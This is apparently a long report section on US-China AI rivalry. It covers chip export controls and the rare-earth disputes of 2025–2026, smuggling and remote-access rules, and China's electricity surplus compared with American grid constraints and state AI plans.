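The H100's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400. But TPP doesn't measure memory speed, the H20's strength, so Chinese companies could still buy a chip that was very good at running trained models.

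In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. China responded within a day or so with limits on critical minerals, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). It banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into some chips and many weapons.

The Biden administration's last big step was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, issued a few days before the administration left office. The rule would have extended licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced a cap, and China remained barred. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison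 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026.

### How China came to dominate rare-earth processing

Rare earths are 17 metals that occur together in the same ores. Most are fairly common, but they are hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and passes the solution through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates the metals a little further. The process leaves toxic and often radioactive waste.

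Until the 1980s the Mountain Pass mine in California was the world's main source of rare earths. China then expanded production, helped by cheap labour, loose environmental rules, government support and good deposits. Bayan Obo, a huge mine in Inner Mongolia, produces rare earths alongside iron ore, and clays in southern China are unusually rich in dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Mountain Pass could not compete on price. It stopped refining in 1998 after wastewater spills and stopped mining in 2002. Much of the magnet industry also moved to China, including a business that General Motors had sold in 1995 to a group with Chinese investors.

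Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining at over 90%. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan, and prices rose sharply. An American company reopened the Mountain Pass mine, but prices soon fell and the company went bankrupt in 2015. China's position has lasted partly because investors remember this. A refinery takes years to build and may lose money if Chinese producers expand in the meantime.

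In 2024 the United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals, though more arrived inside finished magnets. But manufacturers can't finish cars or missiles without the right magnets, so a short interruption can cost far more than the metals are worth. It also leads industries unrelated to AI to put pressure on politicians.

### The confrontation of 2025

President Trump announced large tariffs on most countries on April 2, 2025. Two days later, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. On April 9, the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which stopped the sales. China's new controls did not deter this restriction, presumably because they had not yet caused shortages.

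Shortages of rare-earth magnets began within weeks of China's April 2025 export controls. Chinese officials considered each licence application separately and approved few of them. In May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

The two governments agreed in Geneva that month to suspend most of their new tariffs, but Washington accused Beijing of still holding back licences. It then stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China approved more exports, and in early July Washington lifted the software restriction. Later that month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from such sales.

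The truce nearly collapsed in the autumn. BIS has a blacklist of companies that can't receive American technology without a licence, and many of them had used subsidiaries to get round it. At the end of September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list to any company at least half owned by a listed one. On October 9 China announced much wider rare-earth controls. They covered five more metals and, Global Rift notes, applied for the first time to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long applied its chip controls abroad in much the same way. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

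Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended its October controls, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from November 10 (Federal Register, 2025). But China's April controls, which cover dysprosium and terbium, stayed in force, so it could still slow the supply of the most important magnets.

### The approval of H200 sales

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory is faster too. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from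 Taiwan to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with a review of each application on its merits. Among the conditions in the Federal Register, a company can ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American customers, and buyers must prevent banned companies from using the chips remotely.

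According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Tencent was approved for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. If the buyers had received all the approved chips, the added computing power would have been about as much as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire production in 2026.

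Chinese buyers probably received far fewer AI chips than the 879,000 or more that the U.S. approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the government lists the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved.

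### The Nvidia affair of November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The American government suspects Megaspeed of helping those firms obtain restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that American authorities suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The Justice Department has not publicly accused Nvidia of wrongdoing.

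The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites six unnamed sources who said that Trump approved action against suspected smuggling in May, in August and on November 5, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed it. At the November 5 meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that new controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied one part of this account and did not immediately comment on the rest.

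The department released a new rule in mid-November. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This fits reports that other officials had lost patience with Lutnick.

The rule deals with a gap in the law. The controls covered sales of chips but not access over the internet, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia's newest chips in a Malaysian data centre. BIS now controls the chips according to how the data centre will use them. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. In H100s, the limit is:

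12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3, so a Chinese developer could no longer rent enough for a large training run without American approval. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is American. An exemption for systems that recommend content or products may help ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system.

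On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. The scandal had ended these sales, although Nvidia's licences were still valid. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on these older chips were necessary.

The scandal mostly sped up changes that were already on the way. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the affair, but the title of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* shows that people had expected something like it. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). Three other bills were already moving towards inclusion in the annual defence bill by July 17, when *Beijing denounces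 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. Kimi K3 had come out only the day before, so it can't have been the reason for those bills.

Those three bills are close to becoming law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last senator whose consent was needed gave it on December 3. The AI Overwatch Act would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips' locations. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines, including the DUV machines that SMIC depends on. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House's version of the defence bill included all three by December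 8, and Congress was on track to pass it within days.

Chip tracking may come slowly. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the March version, points out that the government would have up to a year to require tracking and that inspections were optional.

The truce with China continues, but only through short extensions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) report China's extensions. The list of minerals in the last row comes from Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

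| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American approval of H200 sales | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| American rule on remote access | In force; existing data centres have until mid-February to get a licence |
| American Affiliates Rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 | In force |
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
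| China's limits on gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Partly suspended until January 27, 2027 |

### How much of the American retreat do rare earths explain?

Rare earths almost certainly explain why Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule. The two governments suspended their measures in the same deal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the US suspension to January 10, 2027, the same date China chose for its October controls. The link to rare earths is nearly as clear for chip-design software, which Washington restricted during the rare earth dispute and freed from those restrictions when China resumed exports.

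The H20 decision probably had more than one cause. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the government had made H20 sales part of its trade deal on magnets, and Bessent described the restriction as a bargaining chip. But Lutnick also said selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology, which was Nvidia's argument. Huang had met Trump days before the announcement.

The link to rare earths is much weaker for the H200. Trump approved its sale to China more than five weeks after the truce, and neither government had announced the sales as part of the truce. China does not seem to have asked for the chip. It had asked Washington to loosen its limits on high-bandwidth memory, but Washington kept them. Caputo and Curi credit Huang with persuading Trump and Lutnick that sales would discourage China from developing its own chips. Huawei's progress made that argument more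 plausible, so China's chip industry may have influenced the decision more than its rare earths did.

| American decision | Evidence of rare-earth pressure | Likely importance of rare earths |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning the diffusion rule, May 2025 | None known; industry and allies had objected | Very small |
| Lifting limits on chip-design software, July 2025 | Followed talks about rare-earth exports | Very large |
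| Allowing H20 sales, July 2025 | Lutnick and Bessent linked it to the trade talks | Moderate |
| Suspending the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | China suspended its own controls in return | Very large |
| Allowing H200 sales, December 2025 | Came soon after the truce | Small |

The table leaves out restrictions that Washington never imposed. Reuters reports that the administration refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to its blacklist, and Lutnick's warning about a trade war suggests that fear of retaliation was part of the reason. The effect of that fear could be large, but it is hard to measure because Nvidia also opposed many restrictions.

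China's leverage has limits, as November 2026 showed. Washington closed the remote-access gap despite Lutnick's warning. China's Commerce Ministry objected, but on November 24, five days after the rule took effect, it extended the suspension of its mineral controls. China may save rare-earth restrictions for larger disputes because each use encourages the United States to find other suppliers. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon bought a stake in the company that now owns the Mountain Pass mine and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee removes the price risk that ruined the mine's previous owner, but new refineries will still take years to build.

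### The case for controls

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) presents export controls as the best way to keep the American lead. Developers need compute to train models, serve customers and test new methods, so a shortage slows all three. Compute is also easier to control than talent or ideas because few companies can supply advanced chips.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. If Washington blocks chip smuggling, remote access and distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and Chinese companies sell little AI outside a small group of autocracies. If it doesn't, Chinese models are a few months behind. Beijing then deploys them across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and cheap Chinese data centres win customers in poorer countries. Anthropic also worries that companies in a close race would release models with less testing.

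A rough calculation supports the low end of the 12-to-24-month range. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. Suppose again that each side's effective compute grows tenfold a year:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 11 ÷ log 10 ≈ 1.04

An 11-fold advantage therefore gives a lead of about 12 and a half months, while a 24-month lead would require a 100-fold advantage. Slower growth would lengthen the lead, and any remaining distillation would shorten it.

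Anthropic would gain from these policies, since it competes with Chinese developers and buys chips rather than selling them. Its paper also leaves Chinese retaliation out of both scenarios, although China had used rare earth export controls to force Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule six months earlier.

Statements from Chinese companies support the claim that the controls hurt them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted chips "huge, really huge", and MiniMax's founder blamed limited compute for the weaknesses of M4. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, usually dismisses the controls, but its *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes an analyst, Chen Jing, who says that training the next flagship models will be harder. Chen expects existing H20s and H200s to keep current services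 running for six to 12 months.

### Smuggling and rented chips

The chip controls have been very leaky. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad made up more than half of China's computing power in ChinaTalk's middle estimates. Anthropic notes that prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asia.

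CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an earlier case of renting, in which iFlyTek, a speech-technology company on the American blacklist, rented Nvidia's A100s through other companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also struggled to get exporters to follow existing rules. In May 2026 its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reminded them that Chinese-owned companies outside China also need a licence, although this had been the rule since November 2023.

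Critics cite these leaks as evidence that controls can't work. Supporters can cite the same leaks to argue that the short lag of Chinese models in 2026 doesn't prove controls useless, because China has never had to manage without foreign chips. The November rule, which restricts rented chips, should help settle this. If BIS refuses most licences and Chinese models still trail by only a few months in 2028, Anthropic's argument will look much weaker.

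### The case against controls

Opponents argue that controls cost American companies money and push China to build its own chips. China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion after the H20 restriction that April. But sales figures overstate the loss while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can use much of the same factory capacity for other customers. BIS made the same assumption in January 2026, when it required sellers to show that production for China would not reduce the supply for American buyers.

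The effect on Chinese self-reliance is harder to judge. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its national chip fund and its Made in China 2025 plan years before the controls, so it would have pursued domestic chips anyway. That is true of the government but less true of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which had little reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips while they could buy better ones from Nvidia. Chen argues that once developers have done this work, Nvidia will lose much of the advantage it gets from CUDA.

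Beijing has also resisted Nvidia's alternative, which is to keep China dependent on older American chips. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. In September they told large companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. In January 2026 customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. Nvidia's later sales show that Beijing relented somewhat, probably because developers needed the chips for training. Beijing seems to want enough foreign chips to keep its best companies competitive, but not so many that they abandon Huawei.

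Allowing or blocking Nvidia's H200 sales to China may have little short-term effect on Huawei, because neither changes Huawei's scarce supply of high-bandwidth memory. The immediate result of the sales is more computing power for Chinese developers, which is the concern in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

The effect on investment is slower but could eventually be larger. A guaranteed home market makes it easier for Huawei, SMIC and CXMT to pay for new factories, which might start producing around the end of the decade. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on when the most important AI advances will come. Anthropic expects them by 2028, when Huawei should still be three to four years behind Nvidia, so it has good reason to accept faster Chinese chipmaking later in return for a longer lead now. That tradeoff looks much worse to someone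 who expects the advances in the late 2030s.

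## China's electricity supply

Among the inputs to AI, China has its clearest advantage in electricity. In October 2025 OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" with China. A month later Nvidia's Jensen Huang said China would win the AI race, partly because of its lower energy costs, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. China has far more electricity than the United States, but a shortage of chips has left its AI companies with little use for the surplus.

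### Capacity and energy

A power plant's capacity is the most power it can produce at any moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). The energy it produces over time is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW plant running at full capacity all year would produce 8.76 TWh, but a solar farm of the same capacity produces far less because it generates nothing at night and less power under cloud.

The Chinese totals below come from the National Energy Administration (NEA), as reported in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026), Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) and Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026). Most American figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), via its *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) and EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). The growth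 forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in 2026 | 7,170 TWh used by the end of August | About 4,390 TWh generated in the whole year (forecast) |
| Capacity | 4,160 GW in October 2026 | About a third of China's in 2024 |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
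| Expected yearly growth in use, 2026 to 2030 | About 520 TWh | About 84 TWh |

China added ten times as much capacity as the United States in 2025, but the difference is shrinking. In the first half of 2026 China added 158.7 GW, according to Mercom India's *China's Solar Capacity Tops 1.27 TW but Capacity Additions Drop 66%*. Solar additions fell partly because developers had rushed to finish projects in early 2025, before less generous pricing rules took effect. American developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, although 28% of that is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any.

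Comparing capacity also overstates China's advantage. China has about three times the capacity of the United States but uses only a little over twice as much electricity. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,174 hours at full output, or about a third of the time, which was 194 hours fewer than a year earlier, according to 李's *国家能源局发布2026年1-9月份全国电力统计数据* (2026).

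### How much of it is spare

Grid operators keep more capacity than they expect to need, in case plants break down or demand jumps. The usual measure is:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, told Fortune (2025) that China's reserve margin had never fallen below 80% to 100%, while American regional grids typically have about 15%. This comparison has been widely repeated, but the margin depends on which capacity is counted. China had 4,130 GW of capacity in September 2026, about 165% more than the record demand of 1,560 GW it reached that August. Without wind and solar, capacity was about 2,120 GW and the margin only 36%. The lower figure understates the margin, since some wind and solar power is usually available at the peak, but it is a better guide to what China can rely on during a still evening.

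China also had serious power shortages in 2021, when coal was scarce and expensive, and in 2022, when drought cut hydropower in Sichuan. Spare coal and hydropower plants can't prevent such shortages if they lack coal or water. The shortages prompted much of the recent construction, and Goldman Sachs now expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what it expects all the world's data centres to need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in* (2025).

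Data centres put much less strain on China's grid than on America's. The IEA projects in *Energy demand from AI* that data centres will use about 175 TWh more in China in 2030 than in 2024, and about 240 TWh more in the United States. The Chinese increase averages about 29 TWh a year. Chinese officials expect total consumption to grow by about 600 TWh a year, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026), so data centres account for roughly 5% of that growth. In the United States they account for about half. Chinese utilities are already building for factories and electric cars, so they can fit in data centres fairly easily.

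### State grids and long-distance lines

Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run almost all of China's network. They can borrow cheaply from state banks and build the lines Beijing wants before there are enough customers to pay for them. Many separate companies own the American grid, and a line that crosses several states may need approval from each state. American electricity demand was flat for about two decades, so utilities had little reason to build.

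China's best sites for wind, sun and dams are mostly in the west, far from the coastal cities. Sending power that far is practical only at very high voltage, because of how a line loses energy as heat:

loss = (power ÷ voltage)² × resistance

Doubling a line's voltage cuts the power lost in transmission to a quarter for the same power delivered. Since around 2010, China's grid companies have built lines of 800,000 volts and more, some of them over 2,000 kilometres long. The government wants its west-to-east lines to carry more than 420 GW by 2030, about a quarter of current peak demand nationwide.

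Transmission lines can't yet carry all the electricity that western China produces. In the first half of 2025, grid operators rejected 6.6% of China's solar power, up from 3.9% a year earlier, and 34% of Tibet's. Part of China's surplus electricity therefore can't be used where it is generated.

### Moving the computing west

In 2021 the government launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute. It encourages companies to put data centres near power plants in the west, since sending data through fibre-optic cables is cheaper than sending electricity through power lines. Companies built many data centres in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and other provinces with plenty of power. Huawei's Horinger site is in Inner Mongolia.

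Many of the new data centres had too few customers. Reuters reports that some were using as little as 20% of their computing power, partly because data links were too slow for tasks needing an immediate response.

Distance from users is a weak explanation for the empty space in AI data centres. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre and back, plus some delay in the network equipment. Half of DeepSeek's answers take longer than 280 milliseconds to begin, so few users would notice the difference. Training a model inside one data centre depends even less on the distance to users. A shortage of powerful chips and local governments' enthusiasm for building probably explain more of the empty space. Whatever the cause, cheap land and power were not enough on their own to create useful computing.

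### Is Chinese power cheaper?

Estimates of electricity prices conflict. Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters found that industrial electricity bills were 30% lower in China than in the United States. But Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) reports an IEA finding that energy-intensive industries in the European Union paid over twice American prices in 2025 and nearly 50% more than Chinese prices. This implies that Chinese prices for these industries were at least a third higher than American ones. The two estimates probably cover different customers, because very large American factories often pay much lower rates than the average business.

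Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered data centres that use Chinese chips a 50% discount on electricity, bringing the price down to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts the average American wholesale price at 5.2 cents in 2026, but this excludes the cost of delivery.

The provinces offered these discounts after Beijing's September 2025 ban on buying certain Nvidia chips raised the electricity bills of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent (Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025)). Experts estimate that Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20 (Tech Channel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*). That the provinces paid half the bill suggests that ordinary Chinese electricity prices were not low enough to offset the difference.

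### What a less efficient system costs to run

Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told China Daily (2026) that China's growing power supply is meant to offset American chip controls. Comparing Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's standard rack, the GB200 NVL72, shows how far it could offset them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists each system's speed in petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second) and its power draw.

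- Huawei: 559 kilowatts ÷ 300 petaflops ≈ 1.86 kilowatts per petaflop
- Nvidia: 145 kilowatts ÷ 180 petaflops ≈ 0.81 kilowatts per petaflop

The Huawei system therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same computing. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the figure at 2.6 times. One cause is that Huawei connects its chips entirely with optical links, using 14 transceivers per chip to turn electrical signals into light and back. The disadvantage is smaller, at 1.8 times, when measured by memory speed, which matters more for generating answers.

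A company would need 60% of a CloudMatrix to match one Nvidia rack. The table shows the cost of running each continuously for a year. The higher price is what the subsidised centres would pay without their 50% discount.

| | One Nvidia rack | 60% of a CloudMatrix | Extra for Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 145 kW | 335 kW | 190 kW |
| Energy in a year | 1.27 GWh | 2.94 GWh | 1.67 GWh |
| Cost at 5.6 cents per kWh | $71,000 | $165,000 | $93,000 |
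| Cost at 11.2 cents per kWh | $142,000 | $329,000 | $187,000 |

An Nvidia rack costs about $3.9 million with its share of networking and storage, according to SemiAnalysis, or $780,000 a year over five years. The extra electricity for the Huawei system costs about 12% of that annual amount at the subsidised price and 24% at the full price. Cooling would add somewhat to both bills, and a Chinese company would also need a larger building and more electrical equipment.

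Whether Chinese companies pay less than American ones for the electricity to do the same computing depends on which price estimate is right. If Chinese power is 30% cheaper, the electricity bill for Huawei's system is about 1.6 times the American bill for Nvidia's (0.7 × 2.3). A further 50% discount reduces that to about 0.8 times. If the IEA's figures are more accurate, the Chinese bill is at least three times the American one, or at least one and a half times with the discount.

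Cheap power can therefore make an inefficient chip affordable to run, but it can't increase the supply of chips. If every Ascend chip drew as much power as one in a CloudMatrix, the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 2.2 GW, or 0.4% of the capacity China added in 2025. China's power surplus is far larger than these chips would require.

### Does power limit American developers?

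Many people in the industry think electricity constrains AI more in America than in China. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that companies outside China might soon produce more chips than they could turn on. Energy Connects reports that some American utilities tell data centres a connection will take years, while Fishman calls connection "a non-issue in China". Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centres would face a power shortfall of 44 GW between 2025 and 2028. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement in its capacity auction for 2028/29, and the EIA expects PJM's wholesale prices to rise by 41% in 2026.

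Forecasts of a power shortage probably overstate demand, since companies propose more data centres than they finish and often ask for larger grid connections than they initially need. American computing has also kept growing. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of specialised AI data centres worldwide more than tripled in 18 months. The IEA also expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, so chips still limit American companies too.

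Delay costs these companies much more than high electricity prices do. If a $3.9 million rack loses a fifth of its value each year, a year spent waiting for power costs its owner about $780,000. The rack would have used 1.27 million kilowatt-hours in that time, so the owner could pay about 60 cents extra per kilowatt-hour, more than ten times the American wholesale price, and still do no worse than by waiting.

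This is why some developers are building gas-fired plants beside their data centres. Gas turbines sometimes break down and need maintenance, and an AI centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so the IEA calculates that a reliable private supply needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the centre uses. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, so buyers may also have to wait for those. Only about a fifth of the American projects that the IEA tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. The agency expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would help a lot, but even 27 GW is well below Morgan Stanley's estimate of the shortage.

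Batteries can also smooth these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. But battery makers and suppliers of power electronics depend heavily on China for materials, another export Beijing could restrict in a trade dispute.

Federal policy has made the shortage worse. Solar, wind and batteries make up 93% of the capacity that American developers planned for 2026. But the Trump administration opposes renewable energy, and developers have had projects cancelled or delayed. Michael Davidson, who studies energy policy at UC San Diego, told Energy Connects that the government was essentially harming the country's own interests.

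Local opposition is a newer problem. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water and air pollution. The concern about bills is reasonable where supply is tight, because a large new customer can force a utility to build plants and lines, and other customers may share the cost.

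The votes are unlikely to stop the national expansion, since developers can go to thousands of other US towns and counties. Texas, for example, accounts for 40% of the solar capacity and 53% of the battery storage that developers planned for 2026. But moving takes time, and the places with good grid connections are limited. If states adopt similar restrictions, the effect could be much larger. Chinese officials don't face such votes, and several provinces pay data centres to locate there.

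### When electricity would become decisive

An electricity shortage in the US could already matter a good deal. One gigawatt runs about 6,900 GB200 racks, which have the computing power of roughly 1.25 million H100s. Huawei is expected to produce chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026. If American developers fell short by only a few gigawatts, they would lose the use of more computing power than Huawei adds in a year.

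An electricity shortage would slow the United States without putting China ahead, because about 96% of the computing power Nvidia adds in 2026 would have to sit unused for Huawei's output to match the rest. American companies can also put chips in countries with spare electricity.

More efficient AI could delay a power shortage or bring it closer. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. It also estimates that generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If people mostly use the savings to run more agents, demand for power will keep rising.

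Electricity could become decisive around 2030 if China solves its chip problem and the United States does not solve its power problem. In Epoch AI's scenario where Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. Running them at CloudMatrix's efficiency would take about 22 to 33 GW, though newer chips should need less. China could supply this from the spare capacity Goldman Sachs expects it to have, while the United States might struggle to connect as much in a single year.

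Ostrovsky points out that looser export controls could make electricity important sooner. Chinese companies already have partly empty data centres and short waits for grid connections, so they could quickly start using a large shipment of Nvidia's best chips.

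## State plans and changes of government in China and the United States

China's electricity surplus comes partly from building programmes that its government continued for decades. One party has ruled China since 1949, whereas the American presidency changed parties in 2017, 2021 and 2025. Many people conclude that China has the advantage in any long contest. Whether it does in AI depends on whether the Chinese government's steady aims have produced results, and on how much American developers need from their own government.

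### From the 2017 plan to the plan for 2026 to 2030

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*. The State Council also set targets of 150 billion yuan for the "core" AI industry in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cites an estimate of only 15.2 billion yuan for 2017.

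China easily passed the financial targets. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, reports that a state research institute expected the core industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $168 billion) in 2025. That is three times the 2025 target and more than the 2030 target. But which companies count as core AI is a matter of judgement, and the industry would have grown quickly after ChatGPT appeared in 2022 even without a target.

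The planners did not foresee which technology or which companies would matter most. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only a month before the plan came out. The science ministry then named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlyTek as national champions in fields such as self-driving cars and medical imaging, before DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai were founded.

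The plan probably helped more with training people. The education ministry approved AI degrees at 35 universities in 2019 and at hundreds more since. The first students graduated in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot started. Many of them would presumably have studied computing anyway, but companies that recruit only in China benefit from a larger supply of graduates.

In August 2025 the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) shifted the emphasis from building an AI industry to using AI in the rest of the economy. The policy, usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for "intelligent terminals" and AI agents are a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI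 hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). These targets may be easier to meet than they sound, because EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation of the newest five-year plan, lists AI-enabled phones and computers among intelligent terminals. People could therefore bring China much closer to 90% just by replacing their old phones.

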